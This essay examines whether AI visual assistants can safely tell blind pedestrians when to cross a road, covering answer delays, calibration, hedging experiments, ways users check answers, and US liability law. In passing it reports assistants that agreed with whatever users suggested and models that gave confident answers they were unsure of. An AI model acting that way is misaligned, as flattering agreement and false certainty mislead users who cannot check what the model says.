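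On a good connection, the model is usually the slowest part. *Acoustic Field Video for Multimodal Scene Understanding* (2026) presents a system that marks the sources of sounds on a video. Its sensors and processing add about 90 milliseconds, far less than the model takes to write its answer. When one of Li and Yao's answers took more than two seconds, speech synthesis was never the cause.

Developers can speed up the model by giving it a smaller picture. Shrinking the photo from 1,280 to 896 pixels wide cut OpenGlass's median delay from 1,625 to 993 milliseconds. In a separate test with stored photos, going down to 448 pixels halved the remaining delay after capture. But a car 100 metres away, which is about eleven pixels wide in a 768-pixel frame, would be only six pixels wide at 448, so the model would be less likely to detect it.

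### How fast current assistants are

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sighted by Default*, measured delays while nine blind and low-vision people used three assistants to find places and objects. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot with live video, took a median of 2.3 seconds to start speaking after the user stopped. Be My AI, which needs a new photo each time, took 7.4 seconds. The researchers' own live assistant took 2.8 seconds, and the network accounted for only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of that. They call it "real-time" but say this doesn't mean it can warn of obstacles within a second.

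Voice assistants are faster when they don't have to process video. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reported delays of 0.96 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.14 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. Gemini 4 Live is faster than both. Typical delays have therefore fallen from several seconds to two or three seconds for live video and about one second or less for speech alone. Nobody seems to have published figures for Gemini 4 Live answering questions about a moving scene.

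Some other services are moving toward live video, but ChatGPT may lose it. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, the new Live mode doesn't support video, and the older mode that does will retire on 11 December 2026. Unless OpenAI adds video to Live, ChatGPT users will have to go back to sending photos.

An assistant can also start speaking quickly but be slow to give the answer. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that OpenAI's new voice model responds within a second but passes harder questions to a slower model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. A user who asks about the road might hear "let me look" almost at once and then wait several seconds for the fact they need.

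The first answer in a session may take even longer. In a forum post, *6–12s latency on the first model response after a pre-recorded greeting*, a developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 6 to 12 seconds to give its first reply in a session and one or two seconds to give later ones. This is one person's experience with a voice-only product, but someone who opens an app at the kerb to ask a question would face any such delay.

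### How far a car travels in the meantime

At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 metres a second. The table shows how far it would travel during the delays measured by Li and Yao and by Zhao and colleagues.

| Assistant | Median delay | One answer in 20 is slower than | Car travels (median) | Car travels (slow answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGlass, local model | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 13 m | 24 m |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 2.1 s | 7.3 s | 28 m | 98 m |
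| Doubao, live video | 2.3 s | 7.6 s | 31 m | 102 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash through a VPN | 4.9 s | 11.5 s | 66 m | 154 m |
| Be My AI | 7.4 s | 13.9 s | 99 m | 186 m |

Li and Yao start measuring the delay slightly later than Zhao and colleagues, after the system has transcribed the question, so the two sets of delays aren't exactly comparable. The picture's age can also be somewhat less or more than the delay, because OpenGlass takes its photo after the question, whereas people using a photo app often take the picture before they ask.

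Suppose the pedestrian is now at a street with two 12-foot lanes, no parked cars and no signal. The pedestrian needs one second to start after hearing the answer and six seconds to cross. With cars travelling at 13.4 metres per second, the far lane would have to be clear for 7 × 13.4 = 94 metres even if the answer came without delay. If the answer arrives five seconds after the camera takes the picture, the lane must have been clear for about 160 metres when the picture was taken, or about 250 metres if the delay is 11.5 seconds. A car 160 metres away is only about seven pixels wide in a 768-pixel frame, and a slower assistant would have to detect cars that are farther away and look even smaller.

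The same sum shows how long an answer stays good. If the picture shows D metres of clear road and cars travel at v metres a second, the user must hear the answer within

D/v − 7 seconds

of the picture. With 160 metres of clear road, that is about five seconds. With 100 metres, it is less than half a second, and even OpenGlass's median answer would arrive too late. On a 20 mph street, 100 metres would allow about four seconds. All this assumes that drivers don't brake and that the answer is a single word. A three-second sentence uses up another three seconds.

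The slowest answers matter more than the median because they are the most likely to be out of date. Someone who asks Doubao about four crossings a day would get an answer slower than 7.6 seconds about every five days, and one slower than 11.7 seconds about every 25. The user would notice the delay but might not know whether it came before the picture was taken, when it is merely annoying, or afterward, when it can make the answer dangerous.

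Answers about signals can also go out of date. Suppose a walk sign stays lit for seven seconds and the camera captures it at a random moment during that time. One second later, the chance that it is still lit is 86%. The chance falls to 67% after 2.3 seconds, 30% after 4.9 seconds, and zero after 7.6 seconds.

### One frame or many

Unlike a single frame, two frames can show that a car is moving, but they give a poor idea of its speed when it is far away and heading toward the camera. A car 100 metres away and approaching at 30 mph grows from about eleven pixels wide to less than thirteen in the image after one second. At one frame per second, a model would need several seconds of video to estimate the speed well, and by then the car would be much closer.

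More frames also take longer to process. Liu and colleagues found that with 32 frames, one open model took about 4.6 seconds per response and another about 15.5. Faster hardware helps a lot. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model running on recent data-centre chips took about half a second to process 16 frames, but 4.1 seconds to process 256.

Extra frames don't help if the camera is pointing the wrong way. With a 70-degree lens, a camera facing the opposite kerb would see only about 4 metres of the far lane on either side. A car at 30 mph would pass through that view in a little under a second, so a camera taking one frame per second could miss it. If the pedestrian takes three seconds to turn the camera from one side to the other and the answer takes another 2.3 seconds, the first view is more than five seconds old when the pedestrian hears the answer.

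### Ways to keep an answer from going out of date

Running the model near the user shortens the slowest answers the most. Only 2.5% of OpenGlass's local answers took more than two seconds, compared with 53% for Qwen-VL-Max and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the local system needs a laptop with a graphics card, and its small model scored slightly lower than the cloud models. Li and Yao don't claim that the system can guarantee safety at a street crossing.

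A compromise is to use the large, slow model for everything except urgent questions. *Audo-Sight* (2026) describes an assistant that sends urgent questions to small specialised models, which answer faster and with more predictable delays. Ordinary questions still go to the cloud and are answered no faster than before. The assistant also has to recognise which questions are urgent, which is hard when a question like "Is the light on?" could be about a lamp or a pedestrian signal.

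The assistant can also tell the user how old the information is. "The far lane was empty two seconds ago" is more honest than "The far lane is empty", but the user must then work out what could have happened in two seconds while listening for traffic. Saying how long ago something happened is more helpful for a signal, because "The walk sign came on two seconds ago" gives the user an idea of how much crossing time is left. The assistant can only say this if it saw the sign change.

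The assistant could also withdraw an answer that has expired. *Thinking in Streams* (2026), a benchmark for models that watch live video, defines a window during which the condition the user asked about holds. It counts a response as premature before the window opens, timely inside it and delayed after it closes. At a crossing, the deadline has to be earlier than the end of the window, because the road must stay clear until the user reaches the other side. An assistant could estimate that deadline from the length of clear road and the speed of traffic, and say "That took too long, so I'll look again" if it answered too late.

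Cutting off a spoken answer is technically easy. In 60 tests, OpenGlass typically stopped talking within four milliseconds of an interruption. But an answer can't be taken back once the user has acted on it, and a retraction heard in the middle of the road might make someone stop there. An expiry limit also makes a slow assistant decline to answer. With a two-second limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash through the VPN would never have answered.

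Continuous monitoring avoids some of these problems, because the assistant can correct itself when the scene changes. But it has to speak at the right moment and otherwise stay quiet, which the live assistants that users tried in 2025 couldn't do. Song and colleagues tested newer systems on 1,060 tasks, such as saying when water boils. One system designed for live interaction spoke up in 89.9% of the videos in which the event never happened. In a task with four green-light events, an ordinary model prompted every second spoke 104 times. Four messages were correct, 95 were repeats and five came too early. At a crossing, an early message would tell the user that the light was green when it wasn't. The live system spoke three times and missed three of the four events.

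Those tests were lenient about delay. The video paused while a model worked out its response, and a response earned some credit until it was five seconds late. A car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in that time. When the researchers replayed the results with real delays, timing scores for some cloud models fell by as much as 41.5 points out of 100. Systems that reasoned more carefully were better at staying quiet but took about 30 seconds per check.

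Models are improving at this. *BLIP-Live* (Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on human examples of when to speak and what to say, and the model beat baselines by up to 44% on benchmarks of unprompted responses. But even a model with perfect judgement about when to speak leaves the user little time at a road. If a car comes into view 100 metres away and arrives in 7.5 seconds, an alert that takes 2.3 seconds to begin and one second to say leaves the user about four seconds. Someone at the kerb can stay there, but someone who has just stepped off must decide whether to turn back. An alert that takes 7.6 seconds to begin would start after the car had arrived.

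Monitoring is therefore most promising for signals, where the assistant can announce a change and the user can check it against the traffic.

### Questions that can wait

A question about a burner can wait 20 seconds, so a slower and more accurate model is the better choice, and the assistant has time to ask for a second photo. The same is true of the parked van, because "A van hides the near lane" stays true until someone drives it away. A description of what blocks the view therefore stays true much longer than a description of the traffic.

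When a user asks about a step, delay matters more if they keep walking. Stopping before asking avoids the problem. At 1.2 metres per second, someone walks nearly 3 metres during Doubao's median delay, far enough to reach a step that was two metres ahead. One person whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed wanted obstacle warnings to be accurate "to half a second", or about one pace.

*Vid2Coach* (2025), a study of an assistant that helps blind people follow instructional videos, found that users needed fast feedback for time-sensitive cooking but could tolerate delays in craft projects. The assistant used one model for quick responses and a slower one for accuracy. *AROMA* (2025), which tested a cooking assistant, reports that the assistant's visual processing sometimes lagged behind what the cook was doing and warns that this could be unsafe. A question like "Is the burner off?" can wait for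 the slower model, but "Is the oil starting to smoke?" needs a quick answer.

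## Whether stated uncertainty helps the user decide

An assistant could warn the user when its answer is likely to be wrong. Someone who hears "I think the walk sign is lit, but there's glare on it" might listen to the traffic longer before stepping out. Nine participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people get help with technical problems, wanted AI to say when it was unsure instead of sounding authoritative. But a warning helps only if the answer really is doubtful and the user can do something about it.

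### Calibrated is not the same as safe

A model has good calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | stated confidence c) = c

Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant tells people 1,000 times that the road is clear, each time with 99% confidence. About 10 of those answers will be wrong. Someone who gets such an answer at four crossings a day would get a wrong one about every 25 days. Even if only one wrong answer in ten led to a collision, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 per crossing, ten times the highest risk that a lenient weighing of collisions against waiting would allow.

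Calibration can also hide differences between streets. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 answers are about open streets, and one of those is wrong. The other 100 are about streets where a parked vehicle blocks the view, and nine of those are wrong. The assistant's 99% is still correct overall, but a pedestrian beside a parked van has a 9% chance of getting a wrong answer. It would be more useful for the assistant to say 99.9% on open streets and 91% where a vehicle blocks the view.

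An assistant's stated uncertainty can help the user decide only if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

### Answering only some questions

If a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the assistant can decline questions on which confidence is low and answer the rest. Researchers describe this selective answering by its coverage (the share of questions the assistant answers) and its risk (the error rate among those answers).

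In a hypothetical set of 1,000 user questions about traffic, a perfectly calibrated assistant is 99.9% sure of its answers to 500, 99% sure of its answers to 300 and 90% sure of its answers to 200.

| The assistant answers only if it is at least | Questions answered | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure | 100% | 2.4% |
| 99% sure | 80% | 0.44% |
| 99.9% sure | 50% | 0.1% |

The strictest setting cuts the error rate by more than 95% but leaves half the questions unanswered. Those questions probably come mostly from difficult streets, where people most need help. An assistant that never answered would have an error rate of zero, so the error rate means little without the share of questions answered.

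Real models may have to leave more questions unanswered than this. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) cites earlier research on questions about pictures, in which models that used their own confidence scores to decide when to answer could keep the risk low only by answering a small fraction of the questions.

The leading models of 2026 differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions, and its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. In October the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and in November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly, one that guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong in 28% of the answers it gave, while one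 that guessed on 4% of the rest would be wrong in less than 3%.

A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, though. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%. A model with little knowledge can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. None of the questions involve images, so a model that readily says it can't provide a date might still describe a signal that is too unclear to identify in an image.

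### Whether models notice that they can't see

In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refrain from answering when the picture doesn't contain the answer. They surveyed 106 people, excluded responses from those without a visual impairment, and based five tests on the rest. The tests covered culturally specific images, questions in several languages, Braille, assistive devices and short videos. They tested twelve models, although Hildebrandt (2026) reports 13 in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*.

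The models correctly handled only 7.7% to 17.7% of the unanswerable questions about videos. Even with "Not enough information" as an option, most models still handled 50% or less correctly, and others began to decline questions they could have answered. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The models are now old, and the study didn't test live navigation.

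Fauzan and Surya studied the same problem by adding increasingly thick simulated fog to 1,000 photos and asking five small open models to identify an object inside a red box from four choices. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, got 99% right on clear photos, 74% when visibility was about 16 metres, and 25%, the same as guessing, at 4 metres. At 2 metres, its average stated confidence was still 90%. In a smaller test at that visibility, the researchers told it to give a low number if the image was too unclear, and its confidence rose to 96%.

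Giving the models a specific option for declining to answer worked much better. When the choices included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", four of the five models picked it for 85% to 97% of the photos at 8 metres. When "I don't know" replaced it, Qwen3-VL-2B's rate fell from 85% to 53%, though two of the other models hardly changed. The fifth model also picked the longer option for 96% of the clear photos, so it would have been useless as an assistant.

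The most important result for street crossings came from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a car. When the fog was thick enough, or the picture was just a grey rectangle, the models almost always answered "No", usually with very high confidence. The four models that had made good use of the option not to answer almost never used it on these questions.

If an assistant has the same habit, a user who asks "Is there a car coming?" with a sleeve over the lens could hear a confident "No", which is a false clear. The same answer to "Is the road clear?" would be a false alarm. These were small models, and the ones behind current products may well behave better. Developers could easily check this by covering the lens.

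### What hedging does to people's decisions

When a model expresses doubt, the user still has to know what to do with it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with a puzzle. A person who could see the finished pattern told an AI which piece to place, but couldn't see which piece it chose. Another 210 people then read recordings of these exchanges, in which only 36% of the moves were right, and decided whether they would accept each move.

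One group read the AI's original messages, which were often vague or simply repeated the instruction. A second group's messages added a precise description of the piece. For a third group, the researchers also added a hedge to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the answers. For a fourth, they added the same hedge wherever the model's uncertainty was high. A fifth group read the original messages but could see the board.

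| What people had to go on | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Precise description | 57% | 79% |
| Description and well-aimed hedge | 36% | 74% |
| Description and the model's own hedge | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. The precise description expressed no doubt, but it helped a lot because people could compare it with the instruction. The well-aimed hedge helped further. But the model's own hedge left people worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than the description alone, with the gap between right and wrong moves accepted falling from about 21 percentage points to 10.

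The model's hedges did badly because its uncertainty predicted its mistakes no better than chance on the moves in this experiment. More generally, for the three OpenAI models that Poelitz and colleagues tested, hedging whenever uncertainty was above the median would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of right ones.

Suppose an assistant is wrong 1% of the time when it says a crossing is clear, and it hedges 60% of those wrong answers and 45% of the right ones. A hedged "clear" would then be wrong 1.3% of the time and an unhedged one 0.7%. The user would hear a hedge at nearly half of these crossings and learn very little from it. After a few weeks, many people would probably stop paying attention to the hedges.

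The models were particularly bad at noticing look-alikes. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. They were usually about as confident in the wrong piece as they had been in the right one. The pedestrian signals for the two streets at a junction can also be identical, so an assistant that is looking at the wrong signal might have no uncertainty to report.

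The participants in this study had no visual impairment and were judging puzzle moves without time pressure. But in most versions of the study, like a blind pedestrian, they couldn't see what the AI had seen. An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that when an AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure", people agreed with it less often and their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. They still accepted some of them.

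Poelitz and colleagues also summarise experiments in which stated confidence helped less. In one, confidence scores led people to accept confident recommendations more often than doubtful ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. The same could easily happen beside the parked van, where the assistant can tell users to doubt its answer but they may not be able to hear the car either. In another experiment, people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. This is worrying at a crossing because most wrong answers do no harm, so users will often believe the assistant was right when it wasn't.

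### Checking an answer without sight

If the assistant can't reliably indicate when it is wrong, users have to find its mistakes themselves, which is hard without sight. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), participants found only half of an app's mistakes, even after repeating the task. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) uses the terms "verification disability" and "compelled reliance" for this situation.

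Adnin and Das (2024) found that blind people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the context, the stakes, how easily they could check it and how believable it sounds. A question about medicine has high stakes, but the user usually has time to ask a pharmacist or a neighbour. At a kerb the stakes are just as high, but the user has only a few seconds, so most checks that work elsewhere aren't available.

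Prior knowledge of the subject helps users catch errors. One person interviewed for *More Than Just Access* noticed a wrong measurement this way, not because the assistant had flagged any doubt. As with the Be My AI users who relied on memory, this works only where the user already knows the place.

Users can ask follow-up questions to separate what the assistant sees from what it has inferred. In *ADCanvas* (2026), a study of blind people who write audio descriptions for videos, an assistant told a participant that a cake had been baked in a microwave. He asked whether the picture showed a microwave at that point. It didn't, and the assistant explained that on-screen text a few seconds later mentioned one. A pedestrian could likewise ask "How much of the near lane can you see?" before asking about cars.

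But follow-up questions don't always work. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Anthropic's Claude listed what it was unsure of only when asked, and it had earlier stated everything on the list with great certainty. Asking "Are you sure?" may be worse, since the assistants people used in live video tended to agree with whatever the user suggested.

Another approach is to ask several models and look for disagreements. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried this with 15 blind and low-vision people. For each of nine difficult pictures, which included a map, a chart and a medicine container, they collected three descriptions from each of three models. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable. They worked from a single description, a list of all nine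 descriptions of the picture, or a summary of where those descriptions agreed and disagreed.

Participants pointed out an average of 0.5 unreliable claims per picture with a single description, 2.2 with the list and 2.6 with the summary. A few of these were false alarms, such as a correct detail on the map that only some models had mentioned. Participants also rated the descriptions as less reliable with the summary (3.9 out of 7) than with a single description (5.8). One participant had trusted a single description because "it sounded more factual", although it contained some of the worst errors in the study.

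This is some of the best evidence that a system can help blind people catch mistakes without seeing the picture. The approach suits questions about a medicine bottle or the settings on a cooker. It is much too slow for traffic, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reading out disagreements would be difficult in live video. Agreement also doesn't prove that the answer is right, because all nine descriptions could agree that the walk sign is lit when the phone is pointing at the signal for the other street.

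Exploring a picture by touch may also help. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system that let blind people do this in several layers of detail and made them more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. A user could explore a photo of a junction this way at home, but someone at the kerb may have only one free hand and too little time.

### Numbers, words and tone of voice

An assistant can express doubt as a number ("90% sure"), in words ("probably") or through its tone. In Chen and colleagues' study, five participants preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages and two preferred phrases like "moderately supported", which several participants found ambiguous or confusing. The other four wanted no indicator because a plain description sounded more natural.

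When an assistant says "probably", the user doesn't know how sure it is. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ a lot in how much doubt they read into the same hedge, so another user or the assistant's developer may interpret the word differently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that models' hedging words don't reliably match their internal certainty.

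Numbers avoid the ambiguity but can seem more precise than they are. Many people would also take "99% sure" to mean "sure". "About one in a hundred of these answers is wrong" is clearer, but it takes around three seconds to say, during which a car at 30 mph travels 40 metres. It is also useful only if someone has measured the error rate on similar streets.

An assistant could also express doubt through its tone of voice, which takes no extra time. People hear doubt in a speaker's pitch, intonation and hesitation, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use a higher pitch or a softer voice for claims it is less sure of. They haven't tested this. A softer voice would be hard to hear beside traffic, where the user most needs to notice the doubt. One of their participants also disliked the idea because she had struggled to interpret a sound that Seeing AI uses to indicate darkness.

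### Four ways to admit doubt

These findings suggest that it matters more what the assistant says it is unsure about than how it phrases the doubt. Four kinds of message show the difference:

| Message | Does it depend on the scene? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes, so don't rely on this for safety." | No | Nothing in particular |
| "It looks clear, but I'm not completely sure." | Only if the model's doubt does | Wait or ask again |
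| "I can't see past the van." | Yes | Listen for cars from that side, or move |
| "Turn the camera left." | Yes | Get a better picture |

The disclaimer is always true, so the user hears the same words whether the walk sign is in full view or a van hides half the road. It therefore doesn't help them tell the two situations apart. It may help the company in a dispute, and it may be useful once, when someone first installs the app. But repeating it at every kerb delays the answer and makes traffic harder to hear.

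The vague hedge is better only if it comes at the right times, and most of the model's own hedges in the puzzle experiment did not. Even a well-timed hedge doesn't tell the user whether the problem is glare, distance, a parked van or something else. A user who asks again from the same spot will send the same picture and may get a more confident answer.

When the assistant names the limit, the user knows what is missing and can try to find it out another way. Some indirect evidence supports this. Precise descriptions helped people in the puzzle experiment even without a hedge, and most models in the fog study were at least as good at holding back when the option to do so included the reason. Zandi and colleagues also recommend that an assistant say when an image is too dark or blurred. However, the user might assume there are no other limits. Someone who hears "I can't see past the van" may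 conclude that the assistant has checked everything else, including the far lane, which may be outside the picture.

When a better picture would settle the question, the most useful message tells the user how to take one. For a burner, "Move the phone closer to the knobs" will often be enough. But asking for a better picture can also be bad advice. If the user is beside a van, "Turn the camera left" might show the van more clearly, when the assistant would do better to suggest walking to the right, away from it. If no step is likely to help, the assistant should say so, or offer to call a person who can help, before the user spends time turning around to find a better view.

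Nobody seems to have compared how blind pedestrians respond to these four messages. An experiment could do this safely by playing recorded traffic and asking people when they would cross. It would need to measure how often each message stopped people from choosing to cross in front of a car, and how often it stopped them from choosing to cross a clear road.

### Two checks or one

Stated uncertainty might also help by keeping the user listening. Suppose that, out of 10,000 dangerous cars, hearing alone would miss 200 (2%) and the assistant alone would miss 100 (1%). If the two kinds of mistake are independent, both would miss the same car only twice (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01).

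If the user stops listening and relies on the assistant alone, they would miss 1% of the cars, or 100 out of 10,000. They would still be safer than with hearing alone, which would miss 200, but they would miss 50 times as many cars as the 2 they would miss using both. Most people would fall between relying on the assistant alone and using both checks carefully. Someone who still listened, but carelessly enough to miss 20% of the cars by ear, would miss 20 out of 10,000 with the assistant's help.

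The 0.02% is probably too optimistic even for a careful listener, because the two checks can fail together. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(hearing misses) × P(assistant misses, given that hearing has missed)

and the last term may be much larger than 1%. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cars come from behind a large obstacle. Hearing misses 100 of those and the assistant misses 75. Among the other 9,500 cars, hearing misses 100 and the assistant 25. The overall rates are still 2% and 1%. But even if the mistakes are independent within each group, both checks now miss about 15 cars instead of two, nearly all of them behind the obstacle.

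Heavy rain can have the same effect, since it blurs the camera's view and drowns out engines. So can a user's habit of pointing the phone toward the side where they hear traffic, which leaves the other side of the road unchecked by camera or ear. The assistant's voice can also mask the sound of a car, and Zandi and colleagues cite research showing that too much audio impairs navigation.

Quiet electric cars are a more promising case because the camera may detect ones that a blind pedestrian doesn't hear. No study seems to have measured how often assistants and blind pedestrians miss the same cars. Without that measurement, we can't tell from an assistant's accuracy how much it adds to careful listening.

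When the user is standing beside the parked van, listening harder from the same spot may not make up for what the camera is missing, so the assistant should first suggest moving away from the van and then listening again.

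## Who is liable for a wrong answer

Suppose the assistant beside the parked van wrongly says "The road is clear, you can cross", the user steps out, and a car in the near lane hits them. The user could sue the driver, the company behind the app, the supplier of the model and, if the camera was in a pair of glasses, the maker of the glasses. In the United States, where most of this law varies by state, the claim against the companies could rest on negligence (carelessness), a careless false statement, or strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

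### Whether the company owes the user a duty

To win a negligence case, the user must first show that the company owed them a duty of care. In the best-known case about walking directions, Lauren Rosenberg followed Google's directions onto a Utah highway with heavy traffic and no sidewalk, where a car hit her. She sued the driver and Google, and in 2011 a trial judge dismissed her claim against Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google* reprints much of the decision.

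The judge accepted that Google could have foreseen the injury but thought the injury was unlikely. The judge treated Google as a publisher because anyone who typed in the same two places would get the same directions, and reasoned that a duty to check every route would expose it to claims from an unlimited number of people. Google also did not have to anticipate that someone would cross "without looking for cars".

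Most of this reasoning doesn't apply well to a visual assistant. The assistant bases its answer on one person's camera view at one moment, and only that person receives the answer. The company only has to handle the picture it has, not inspect every road in advance. A company that designs a product for blind people also knows that they can't look for cars.

The decision also doesn't bind other courts. Balasubramani suggests in *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information* that a paid satellite-navigation service, which arguably deals with each customer individually, might have fared worse than Google.

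Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, gives the user a more direct basis for a claim. Under this section, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to a person who reasonably acts on it. They can be careless in checking the information or in communicating it. A separate rule covers people who lose only money, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained in 2024.

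In 1990 the Supreme Court of California applied section 311 to a parole officer whose assurances had allegedly led a woman to take less care of her own safety. A lower court had looked for a special relationship between the two, but the Supreme Court held that the law requires one only when the complaint is that someone failed to act. By that reasoning, a company whose assistant says "The road is clear" is in a much weaker legal position than one whose assistant declines to answer.

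In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company could make a similar argument about a visual assistant's answers. The harm in the Air Canada case, however, was financial and amounted to only a few hundred dollars.

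### Whether the company was careless

A wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness, since even a careful company's model will sometimes be wrong. The judge in Rosenberg's case used a common test, the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a company could spend $500,000 a year on making its assistant recognise when something blocks the view. If this would prevent one serious collision every five years, and such a collision does $5 million of harm, the expected saving is $1 million a year. Leaving the check out would be negligent.

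The company's position gets worse if users have already reported the problem. In 2023 the family of a man named Paxson sued Google after he followed its map onto a collapsed bridge and died. According to McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), residents had told Google about the bridge, and the court papers include one woman's report and what appears to be an automatic reply thanking her. These are the family's allegations, but a lawyer might make similar use of old complaints that an app reads the signal for the wrong street.

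A true statement can also be careless if it misleads by leaving something out. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers wrote letters recommending a school administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and a pupil at his next school sued. The Supreme Court of California let the misrepresentation claims proceed because the letters were misleading half-truths. A user who was told "No cars in view" beside the van could similarly argue that an assistant that mentions the empty part of the road must also mention the part it can't see.

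### Causation, the user's fault and the driver

The user must then show that the answer caused the injury. If they listened, heard no traffic and would have crossed anyway, the wrong answer didn't cause the collision. Balasubramani thought Rosenberg would have had serious trouble proving causation even if Google had owed her a duty. A user who asked "Is it safe to cross?" and stepped out right after hearing "You can cross" has a better case than one who heard a description and waited at the kerb for ten seconds before crossing.

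Companies will also say that the user was careless. American courts generally judge a disabled person against a reasonable person with the same disability, so a blind pedestrian isn't at fault for failing to look. A jury might still blame them for not listening, or for relying on an app whose terms forbid its use at crossings. The terms are a weaker defense if the user never learned of the ban, or if the company's advertising encouraged outdoor use.

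An injured pedestrian would usually sue the driver first. American states' white cane laws require drivers to give way to, or take special care around, pedestrians with a white cane or guide dog. But a driver can't give way to someone hidden behind a van. At 30 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 66 feet before braking and about 43 more while braking hard. If the user came into view less than about 110 feet ahead, even a careful driver couldn't have stopped in time, and the company might be the only defendant at fault.

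When several parties share the blame, the amount the user can recover depends heavily on the state. Suppose a jury finds that the user lost $600,000 in medical bills and earnings, adds $400,000 for pain and suffering, and puts 60% of the fault on the driver, 25% on the app company and 15% on the user. In California, a negligence award would fall by the user's 15%, leaving $510,000 for the financial losses. The driver might not be able to pay, because California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for one person's injuries. In that case, the user could collect the full $510,000 from the company, plus the company's 25% share of the $400,000, for a total of $610,000. In Virginia and a few other states, any carelessness by the user that helped to cause the collision would usually defeat the claim.

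Some European countries make the driver's insurer compensate an injured pedestrian almost regardless of fault. In France, a pedestrian with an officially recognised disability of at least 80% can get compensation unless they deliberately sought their injuries. An app user who qualifies would have little need to sue the app company, though the insurer might try to recover some of the money from the company.

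### Whether an answer is a product

Under strict product liability, the user would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They would still have to show that the assistant counts as a product and that it was defective.

Two mushroom hunters became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe. They sued its American publisher and lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), decided by a federal appeals court that covers California. The court reasoned that the ideas in the book were not a product, though the paper and print might be, and that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The publisher had neither written nor edited the book, whereas an AI company's own system produces the answer.

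The same appeals court followed the ruling in 1993 in *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, which also concerned a publisher's duty to check facts.

The mushroom hunters' best argument relied on four earlier decisions, three of them against the chart maker Jeppesen, which held that aviation charts were products. One chart had failed to show the highest land immediately around a landing site. Sneed left those decisions standing but compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use while doing something dangerous, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. He noted that a faulty compass can cause injury by leading its owner over a cliff. He added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong with the compass, but the court didn't decide anything about software.

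A visual assistant seems closer to the compass. Someone who asks whether the walk sign is lit wants a reading, much as a pilot wants the height of a hill, rather than the company's ideas about pedestrian signals. The clearest case is an app that only reads signals. A general chatbot is harder to classify because the same model also writes poems and discusses politics.

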